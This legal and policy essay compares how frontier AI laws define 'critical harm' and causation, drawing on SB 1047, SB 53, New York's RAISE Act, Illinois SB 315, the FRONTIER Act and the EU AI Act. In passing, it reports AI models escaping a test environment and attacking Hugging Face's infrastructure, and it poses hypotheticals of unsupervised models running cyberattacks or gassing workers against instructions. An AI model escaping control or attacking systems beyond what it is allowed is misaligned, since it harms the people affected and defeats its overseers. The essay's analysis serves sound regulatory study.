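# Defining "critical harm" in AI law, and extending testing duties to models derived from a covered model

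## The laws and the basic terms

Frontier AI laws are statutes that apply only to the largest and most capable artificial intelligence models. Legislators wrote them to prevent a short list of very large harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. The California legislature passed the first such bill in the United States, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted narrower laws. The European Union has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a federal bill has been before the US House of Representatives since July 2026.

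SB 1047 never took effect, but it is arguably still the fullest attempt to define "critical harm" and to extend a developer's duty to test for it from a model to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and altered versions of the model. The bill defined critical harm by listing the outcomes that would count. Later legislators kept some of this, reworded much of it and dropped the rest.

### Making and changing a model

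A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next word or part of a word. It repeats this step to produce a whole answer. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, defined a weight as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill, has nearly the same definition.

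Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of words the errors shrink, and the model learns grammar, programming and a good deal of chemistry. Nobody writes these abilities in by hand, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the weights, so developers find out what a model can do mainly by trying it.

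American legislators have mostly gauged a model's size by the amount of arithmetic that went into training it. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so whole-number arithmetic counts too.) Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

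A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 operations, which is the figure in most of the American laws. The rule assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so their estimates must count only the weights in use.

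FLOP in this sense is the total number of operations, not the number per second. SB 1047 also used a measure of speed. Its definition of a "computing cluster", which applied to the data centres where training happens, required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that minimum speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer on the same machines because no run keeps every chip fully busy.

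Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually with far less computing power than the original run. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune it to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The California Legislature used a wider term, "post-training modification", for any change to what a model can do, including giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. Connecting a model to a web browser and a program that runs code does not change its weights, but it can allow a model that only answered questions to carry out tasks.

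In distillation, a developer collects a large number of one model's outputs and trains a second model on them, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities. The second model may contain no copy of the first one's weights, and its developer may never have seen them, because saving the answers from ordinary paid access can be enough.

A developer's control over later changes to a model depends on how it releases the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Outside researchers and small firms can then study and adapt the model and run it privately, but the developer cannot see what they do with it or recall the copies.

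### What a legislator has to define

Almost none of the software that people call AI could help anyone cause mass casualties. A law aimed at the few models that might has to cover them without also covering spam filters and tax chatbots. It needs a definition of harm that excludes ordinary fraud and single fatal accidents, and that makes clear how much a model must contribute before the harm counts. It also needs a definition of the models it covers, preferably one that a company can apply to its own models before any harm occurs. A model's size isn't enough to determine whether it is dangerous, so the law needs some kind of test as well.

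A weakness in one of these causes problems for the others. If the harm is vague, nobody knows what to test for. If the test is unreliable, the legislator has to rely more on the definition of covered models and will be tempted to make it broad, which brings back the problem of regulating everybody.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. They also point out that some of the risks are no longer hypothetical. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have accessed outside databases without authorisation. Such incidents can be far less serious than the harms legislators had in mind in 2024, but they involve some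 of the same abilities.

AI laws and bills use terms that overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable. SB 1047 used "critical harms" and "covered models". The state laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois use "catastrophic risk" and "frontier models", as does the federal bill. The European Union refers to "systemic risk" from "general-purpose AI models".

### From SB 1047 to the state laws of 2026

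Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He and his colleagues changed it substantially over the next six months, so descriptions from that spring often don't match the final version. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training began, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying he shared its goal but objected to its reach.

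He then convened a group of researchers and policy experts to advise on a better law. According to Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025), the group recommended "targeted interventions" in June 2025, and Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, accordingly. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models before deploying them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against it. Anthropic supported it, as did some opponents of SB 1047, including the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who Tran says praised the new bill as more balanced. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on basic questions of implementation,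 including how much detail the frameworks should contain.

New York enacted its law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in a more roundabout way. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after negotiating with lawmakers for a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that would rewrite it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The resulting law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

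Readers therefore have to check which version of the RAISE Act a summary describes. Much of what commentators wrote in December 2025 and early 2026 concerns provisions that the March amendment replaced, and the old figures were still in use in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum that the law firm Skadden published after the Illinois signing that month, listed New York's casualty threshold as 100 people and its minimum computing cost as $100 million. The final text has the same casualty and computing thresholds as California's law. If a summary uses the term "critical harm" for what New York regulates, it describes the 2025 bill.

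Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, a requirement that California's legislators had tried to impose through SB 1047.

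The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of the same approach, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This seems right, as the laws differ mostly in details. For example, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a similar law in 2026, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

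### The European Union and Congress

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers much more than catastrophic risk, from hiring software to medical devices. One chapter sets rules for general-purpose models, with further duties for those that pose systemic risk. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines.

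The United States has no comparable federal statute. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) places the draft within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote and a White House executive order on AI security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) highlights the most controversial provision, under which federal law would override state laws for three years. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against preemption.

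Obernolte and Trahan took the part on frontier models and, with four cosponsors, introduced it on 23 July as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three states has given its officials. It keeps preemption in a different form, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the preemption clause targets.

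The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. A month later a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pushing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. No such session appears to have taken place. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November Trahan published a new summary under which more protective state laws would stand, so the sponsors' position on preemption may be shifting.

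In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would give developers a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had not yet published any text. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill from either chamber that it has not passed by then lapses. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

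## The kinds and sizes of harm that count

SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm: mass casualties from certain weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model that nobody was closely supervising, and other harms just as grave. The harm counted only if a covered model or a derivative of one had "caused or materially enabled" it. The wording of each kind, and the wording that later replaced it, affects which disasters a developer has to plan for.

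### The four kinds in SB 1047

The weapons category covered mass casualties that resulted when someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Financial damage alone did not qualify, however large. For example, a radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, would have been outside the category if it closed the Port of Los Angeles for a year but killed nobody.

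The California Legislature did set a sum for cyberattacks. An attack had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and its target had to be critical infrastructure, meaning assets, systems or networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, public health or safety in the state. Power grids and hospitals easily fit that definition, but a chain of casinos probably doesn't, even though hacking one could cost just as much. The model had to conduct the attack itself or provide "precise instructions" for it. It is less clear whether only writing the malware would have counted, since the user gets a working program with no explanation, but a court might well hold that a program is a set of precise instructions.

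The category for crimes applied to a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and it had the same threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. No court can convict a model, and it is hard to say what criminal intent would mean for one, so the drafters made the test whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. Only crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, which excluded ordinary mistakes. If a model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and caused an explosion, the case would depend on whether a human operator who made the same error would have been grossly negligent or merely careless. The test doesn't solve the problem of intent, since someone still has to decide what state of mind to attribute to the hypothetical human.

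The bill did not define "damage". Destroyed equipment and ransom payments would surely have counted. Lost sales, staff overtime and cancelled operations might not have, though they can make up most of the cost of a large cyberattack. From 2026, the $500 million threshold was to rise every year with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, it would have reached about $672 million after ten years.

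"Mass casualties" had no definition either. Emergency services tend to use the phrase for any event that injures more people than local crews and hospitals can handle, which might mean a dozen people in a rural county and hundreds in Los Angeles. A developer's lawyers would have argued for a high number because the phrase appeared next to nuclear weapons and a sum of $500 million.

This gap probably mattered less than it seems to for a developer deciding what to test. A model that can help someone make a contagious pathogen could threaten far more than a few dozen people, so the developer would have had to treat it as dangerous on any reading. The gap would have mattered in court after a disaster with a few dozen victims.

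The last category was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity". It would probably have covered the closed port, and perhaps a ruinous attack on a company that was not critical infrastructure. It would also have covered dangers nobody had thought of in 2024, which is the usual purpose of such a clause.

The catch-all clause would have left developers uncertain about what to test for. SB 1047 would have required them to test for critical harm before release. They could hire biologists and security researchers to look for the listed dangers, but they couldn't design a test for a danger nobody had described. American courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items, which might have narrowed the clause. But the clause compares harms by severity, so a judge could have read it to cover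 any comparably severe harm. A catch-all is easier to defend as a ground for state action after something has gone wrong than as an instruction about what to test, and SB 1047 used the same definition for both.

### What later legislators changed

New York's 2025 bill kept the term "critical harm" but replaced mass casualties with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon or from a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, and the bill had no catch-all category. It didn't list cyberattacks separately, but hacking is a crime, so a cyberattack by a model acting alone would have counted.

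SB 53 went further in the same direction. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's final law and the Illinois law use the same figures.

| Text | People harmed | Financial damage | How the harm must come about | Can separate events add up? |
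|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no definition | At least $500 million, rising with inflation; no such alternative for weapons | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model under limited human oversight; other harm of comparable severity | Yes for a "series of cyberattacks"; otherwise no rule |
| New York's 2025 bill | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapon; crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | No rule |
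| SB 53 (in force 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, leaving out lost share value | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; model evading control | No: "a single incident" |
| FRONTIER Act (sponsor's summary, 2026) | 50+ dead or seriously injured | $1 billion+ in property damage | Help with a CBRN or cyber weapon; the same unsupervised conduct as in SB 53; model evading control | No: a single incident |
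| EU AI Act (2024) | No number | No number | Serious effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale | No rule |

The casualty figure in SB 53 combines deaths and serious injuries, so one death and 50 serious injuries are enough to meet it. Many summaries leave out the injured. Even the synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis legislators had at the bill's September hearing, refers to "more than 50 deaths".

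SB 53 counts harm only if it happens in one of the ways the law lists. SB 1047 covered any crime in the Penal Code that required at least gross negligence, whereas SB 53 names only murder, assault, extortion and theft, which leaves out arson and manslaughter. But SB 53 doesn't limit cyberattacks to critical infrastructure, and it counts financial damage from weapons, so the closed port would now qualify if the model had given expert-level help. It also adds great damage done by a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", even if the model commits none of the four crimes.

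SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a "single incident", but doesn't define that term. It is grammatically unclear whether the phrase applies to the casualties or only to the property damage, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read it as applying to both. Similar wording led to years of litigation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center disputed whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different policies.

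A late amendment to SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity. Without it, a minor hack of a large listed company might have counted as a catastrophe if the news cut the value of the company's shares by a billion dollars. Property does include intangible property, so destroyed data can count.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't adjust its dollar figure for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, the $1 billion threshold would fall to about $744 million in today's money after ten years. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to review the figure. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the threshold.

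The federal FRONTIER Act mostly follows SB 53. The important addition, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, is that help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon counts in the same way as help with a biological weapon, if the help was not otherwise publicly available. The summary doesn't define "cyber weapon".

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets no numerical threshold for harm. It defines systemic risk by the reach of the most capable general-purpose models and their foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific and names CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes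 that the EU covers "more models, more risks, and a wider set of harms" than any American state law. A European developer therefore has the same difficulty as one facing SB 1047's catch-all, but across a much wider range of harms.

The AI Act defines a "serious incident", which a developer must report, more concretely. The death of one person is enough, a far lower threshold than in America. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that "property" in this definition seems to mean physical objects. A cyberattack that wipes out a billion dollars' worth of data might therefore not count as harm to property, though it could under California's law. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines try to fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches.

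### Three invented incidents

The American definitions look similar, but particular cases make their differences easier to see. For now, we leave aside how much the model has to contribute. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a risk rather than an event, so under them the question is whether a developer would have to plan for such an incident.

A criminal gang uses a model to plan a ransomware attack on a Californian hospital group. The model finds weaknesses in the group's network and works out, step by step, how to lock its files. One gang member directs the attack, choosing the targets and approving each stage. The attack costs $700 million and nobody is seriously hurt.

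This is a critical harm under SB 1047 because hospitals are critical infrastructure, the model gave precise instructions, and the damage is well over $500 million. It falls outside New York's 2025 bill and SB 53, but only partly because of the amount of damage.

In SB 53, the words "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" come before both the cyberattack and the list of crimes, so they apply to both. A person who picks the targets and approves each stage is intervening meaningfully, so the attack would fall outside the definition even if it cost $7 billion. One could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, since the developer had presumably trained it to refuse such requests. That seems a stretch, because the gang got around the developer's safeguards, while the model did what its user wanted.

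This result is odd because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified including cyberattacks partly on the ground that a frontier model can write malware, which used to take a skilled programmer. That concern applies to models that help human attackers, and the definition leaves most of them out. The gap may be smaller in practice, because someone who gives a model one instruction and leaves it to run is arguably not supervising it, and more attacks will look like this as models become better at working alone. A developer that tests whether its model can carry out an attack alone will also learn a good deal about how much it could help a person. Still, SB 53 doesn't oblige the developer to plan for attacks that a person directs.

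The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons would close much of this gap. The hospital attack would still be too small to count if it cost $700 million, but it could count if it cost $7 billion, provided that ransomware is a cyber weapon and the gang could not have found the same help elsewhere.

Suppose an AI model working without supervision breaks into 40 small California water companies over ten weeks, using the same software flaw each time. Each attack does $30 million in damage, for a total of $1.2 billion.

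SB 1047 clearly covers these attacks because it refers to a "series of cyberattacks". New York's 2025 bill probably covers them too, since it had no single-incident rule. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, coverage depends on whether the attacks count as one "incident". There is a decent argument that they do, because one model exploited one flaw in one campaign. But the attacks hit 40 companies on different days, so a court could count them as 40 incidents of $30 million each, each far below the threshold. The argument for a single incident would be much weaker if 40 different customers had used copies of the model in the same way.

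In a hypothetical case, a model with access to a factory's control system releases chlorine gas, against its instructions and with nobody watching. Sixty workers suffer lasting lung damage, but nobody dies and the property damage is trivial.

New York's 2025 bill doesn't cover these 60 injuries, because its threshold is 100. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do, as long as the release happened in one of the ways they list. A model that defies its user and gasses the staff has very likely evaded control or done something that would be assault if a person did it. If it had opened the valve through a misunderstanding, it might have done neither, and the injuries would not count. Under SB 1047, whether they count depends on whether 60 injured people are "mass casualties". They probably are, but the bill doesn't define the term, and a case like this would have led to a lawsuit over its meaning.

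SB 1047 would have covered the first two incidents and probably the third. SB 53 clearly covers only the last, for which its numerical threshold improves on SB 1047's phrase.

### Where the numbers came from

There seems to be no public explanation for any of these figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did explain SB 53's categories. The governor's working group had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older tools such as search engines, and the committee argued that each category involved something that had previously required an expert. But when it discussed the definition, it cited the figures of 50 people and $1 billion without giving a reason for either.

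The thresholds most plausibly came from bargaining. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes them as "always a compromise" between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. After California settled on its figures, others borrowed them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in October 2026 that the threshold in the company's draft federal bill came directly from California law.

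When the US Department of Transportation weighs the cost of a safety rule, it values each death prevented at a little over $13 million. At that value, 51 deaths come to just under $700 million, and $1 billion corresponds to about 75 deaths. SB 53's thresholds for deaths and for dollar damage are therefore in roughly the same range, although there is no sign that anyone made this calculation at the time. The comparison works less well for injuries, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death.

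So the numbers are largely arbitrary, as are speed limits and most other numbers in law. But a developer can plan around an arbitrary number more easily than around "mass casualties". The exact figure matters little for the worst dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, which would exceed any of the thresholds many times over. It matters more for cyberattacks, where losses of several hundred million dollars are realistic and moving the threshold from $500 million to $1 billion excludes them.

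### Slow, scattered and near-miss harms

A more serious objection is that the definitions leave out harms that build up gradually. Suppose a model runs a fraud without supervision and takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 people. The total is $1.2 billion, and SB 53 lists theft by false pretence, but it would be hard to call 600,000 separate thefts a single incident. A popular chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people over a year, one at a time, would be even further outside the definitions. The American definitions also omit large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the EU includes.

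Defenders of the narrow definition can point out that other laws already deal with many of these harms. SB 53 doesn't replace a developer's other legal duties, so victims of fraud or bad advice can still sue, and regulators can still act. Slow harms also give people time to notice and respond, unlike a released pathogen. This is a good answer for bias or consumer fraud, but a poor one for the 40 water companies, because the law is meant to address unsupervised cyberattacks, and splitting one into smaller attacks doesn't make it less alarming.

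It doesn't help much with near misses either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. LawAI puts the number of agents (copies of a model working on their own) at roughly 1,200, 700 of which took part in the attack. This was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, so it matched two of the ways a model can cause harm on SB 53's list, but it caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. LawAI argues that California's incident definition, which relies on the same thresholds or on actual injury, will often miss events like this one.

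LawAI recommends that developers report escapes and autonomous attacks whether or not anyone is hurt, and any death or serious injury that a model materially contributes to in one of the listed ways. It would also add harm through automated AI research, which SB 53's closed list omits. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 has already directed state officials to propose a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. This change would leave the definition of catastrophic risk as it is, which seems sensible. A high threshold is reasonable for deciding which disasters a company must plan for, but a state needs reports of much smaller events if it wants early warning.

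### The dispute over the 50 deaths

Few people outside the field paid attention to these numbers until 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

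Many readers took this as a statement of how many deaths Anthropic would accept. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Truthdig put it most bluntly in its headline, *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) complained that technology companies would get to dictate acceptable body counts.

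Cimino replied that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. The consultant Neely (2026) argued similarly in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for using one government power, blocking a release, does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. He was less comfortable that a company the law would regulate had proposed where to set the threshold.

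Laws about catastrophes single out the largest harms because liability handles them badly. A company that causes 30 deaths can usually compensate the families, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. No company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of lawsuits does much less to prevent one. This also explains why the definitions depend much more on the size of the possible harm than on the expected number of deaths. A model with a 90 percent chance of killing 40 people falls below the threshold, while one with a one in a thousand chance of killing 10,000 may meet it, even though its expected toll is 10 deaths instead of 36.

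These replies work well for SB 53, where the threshold mainly determines what a developer's plans and reports must cover. Conduct that was already illegal stays illegal, even if the harm falls below the threshold. The replies are less convincing for Anthropic's draft, which uses the same threshold to limit what the government can do. As Stanciuc describes it, the draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's assurance about the government's other tools. If officials expected a model to kill 30 people, the law would give them no way to stop its release, and the families' right to sue afterwards is a weak substitute.

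The draft's thresholds are essentially the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, although critics compared the draft unfavourably with it. Any objection to the number itself also applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

The figure is even harder to defend in a law that limits liability. Fortune (2026) reported that an Illinois bill from earlier in 2026, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for harms that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Developers would have stopped being liable once harm reached the threshold, so the threshold could not be defended on the grounds that victims can always sue.

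Mowshowitz thinks the complaints about the 50-person threshold are valid and were just as valid when California adopted it. He argues that supporters of regulation had to accept high thresholds in 2024 and 2025 because opponents could frighten people with stories about what lower ones might cover. He believes the balance of power has since shifted, partly because the Hugging Face breach gave legislators a real example to work from. Cimino also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but did not suggest a new number.

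## When a model counts as having enabled the harm

Most people who carry out large attacks from now on will probably use an AI model for something, even if only to translate a manual or edit an email. A law that counted every such harm would require developers to plan for most of the world's serious crime. American legislators have therefore required a stronger link between the model and the harm, and the main wording of that requirement has changed twice since February 2024.

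### From "significantly more difficult" to "materially contribute"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener first introduced it, defined a model as having a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms, and if causing that harm without any covered model would be "significantly more difficult". The developer had to judge how much more difficult it would be. Because the test concerned what the model could do, it applied before anyone had come to harm.

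The bill's wording was "a covered model", so a developer couldn't excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. But the bill didn't define "significantly" or specify whether difficulty meant time, money, skill or the chance of success.

By August the legislators had dropped this test in favour of the phrase "caused or materially enabled". "Caused" suits a model that carries out an attack itself, and "materially enabled" suits one that helps a person do it. An earlier draft had only "enabled". Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, takes "materially" to mean that the model's contribution must be significant and have made a difference to the outcome. He thinks courts would probably have read "enabled" alone that way too.

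The phrase had to work both before and after a disaster. Before release, a developer can only estimate how much the model would help a typical attacker. After a disaster, investigators might have the attacker's conversations with the model and could see what the attacker learned from it. To help investigators, the California Legislature included a requirement that developers take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, back to the model.

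SB 53's definition, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, uses "materially contribute" rather than "enable". It requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model, from building it to releasing it, will contribute to the harm in this way. In ordinary English, contributing to a harm takes less than enabling it. Someone who hands an arsonist a second can of petrol contributes to the fire but doesn't make it possible.

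"Material" appears twice in this definition, and the law doesn't explain it. The risk has to be material, which probably excludes a plot with almost no chance of happening, even if the model would be decisive in it. The contribution also has to be material, which excludes a likely plot in which the model would do very little. For weapons, the model's help must also be "expert-level". A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 3506, referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which seems easier to meet.

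The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both adopt California's wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three definitions "virtually identical" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If a court in one state decides what "materially contribute" means, courts in the other two will probably consider its ruling.

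### What the laws exclude

The original SB 1047 defined hazardous capability without exceptions. The final version's definition of critical harm had three, and the later state laws kept two of them in altered form.

The public-information exclusion applied to harms that came from information an "ordinary person" could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model or a derivative. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the example of bioweapon "cookbooks" that anyone could find with a search engine. The exclusion covered only harms from information, so it would not have helped the developer of a model that carried out a cyberattack itself.

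The exclusion was less clear about information that is public but scattered. Suppose a method for making a toxin is spread over 40 scientific papers, all free to download. An ordinary person could open them all, but couldn't pick them out of several million, put the steps in order or notice that one contains a mistake. The exclusion applies if "information" means the individual facts, but not if it means the finished method. The first reading exempts much of what would make a model useful to an amateur.

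SB 53 mostly settles this. Its exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", and 40 papers are not in a similar form to a single set of instructions. But SB 53 no longer mentions an ordinary person, so an obscure document that only a specialist would think to look for may now count as public. The New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives have the same exclusion.

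The combined-software exclusion in SB 1047 applied to harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. Suppose a gang in Brazil obtains a hacking program with menus in Russian and connects a chatbot to it to translate them. The program can break into the same networks as before, so harm it caused would have fallen outside the definition. The harm would have counted if the chatbot had chosen which security flaws to attack.

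Under SB 53, the test is instead whether the model materially contributed to the harm. The chatbot may well have done so, because the gang couldn't have used the program without it. The new wording therefore narrows the exclusion. It now excludes hardly anything, because a risk meets SB 53's main definition only if the model would materially contribute to the harm.

SB 1047 also excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. "Storage" would have included keeping the weights so carelessly that thieves could copy them. It is hard to think of a harm that this exclusion would remove if read literally, because if a model enabled an attack, so did the developer's creation of the model.

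Mowshowitz reads the exclusion as requiring that the developer's failure to take reasonable care, and not just the model, contributed to the harm. This reading is more sensible than the literal one, though the exclusion doesn't mention care. SB 53 has no separate exclusion of this kind because its main definition already refers to the developer's acts. It adds an exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government, but that exclusion has nothing to do with causation.

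### How courts decide what caused an injury

These phrases are not entirely new to lawyers, because tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them, has long had to decide when one person's act caused another's injury. Courts usually start with the but-for test, which is whether the injury would have happened anyway without the defendant's act. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would apply this test to developers by asking whether the attacker could "have just caused the harm anyway".

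The but-for test gives strange results when there are two sufficient causes. If two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house either fire would have destroyed alone, each can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway. To avoid letting both off, courts ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. California juries usually apply this standard, which requires a factor to be more than remote or trivial. In most cases, though, an act that made no difference to the outcome is not a substantial factor.

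Causation is also harder to establish when the injury comes through someone else's deliberate crime. Courts have often held that the crime breaks the chain of causation, so only the criminal is responsible. They make an exception when the danger of such a crime was the reason the defendant should have taken more care. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after a series of burglaries can be liable for the next one.

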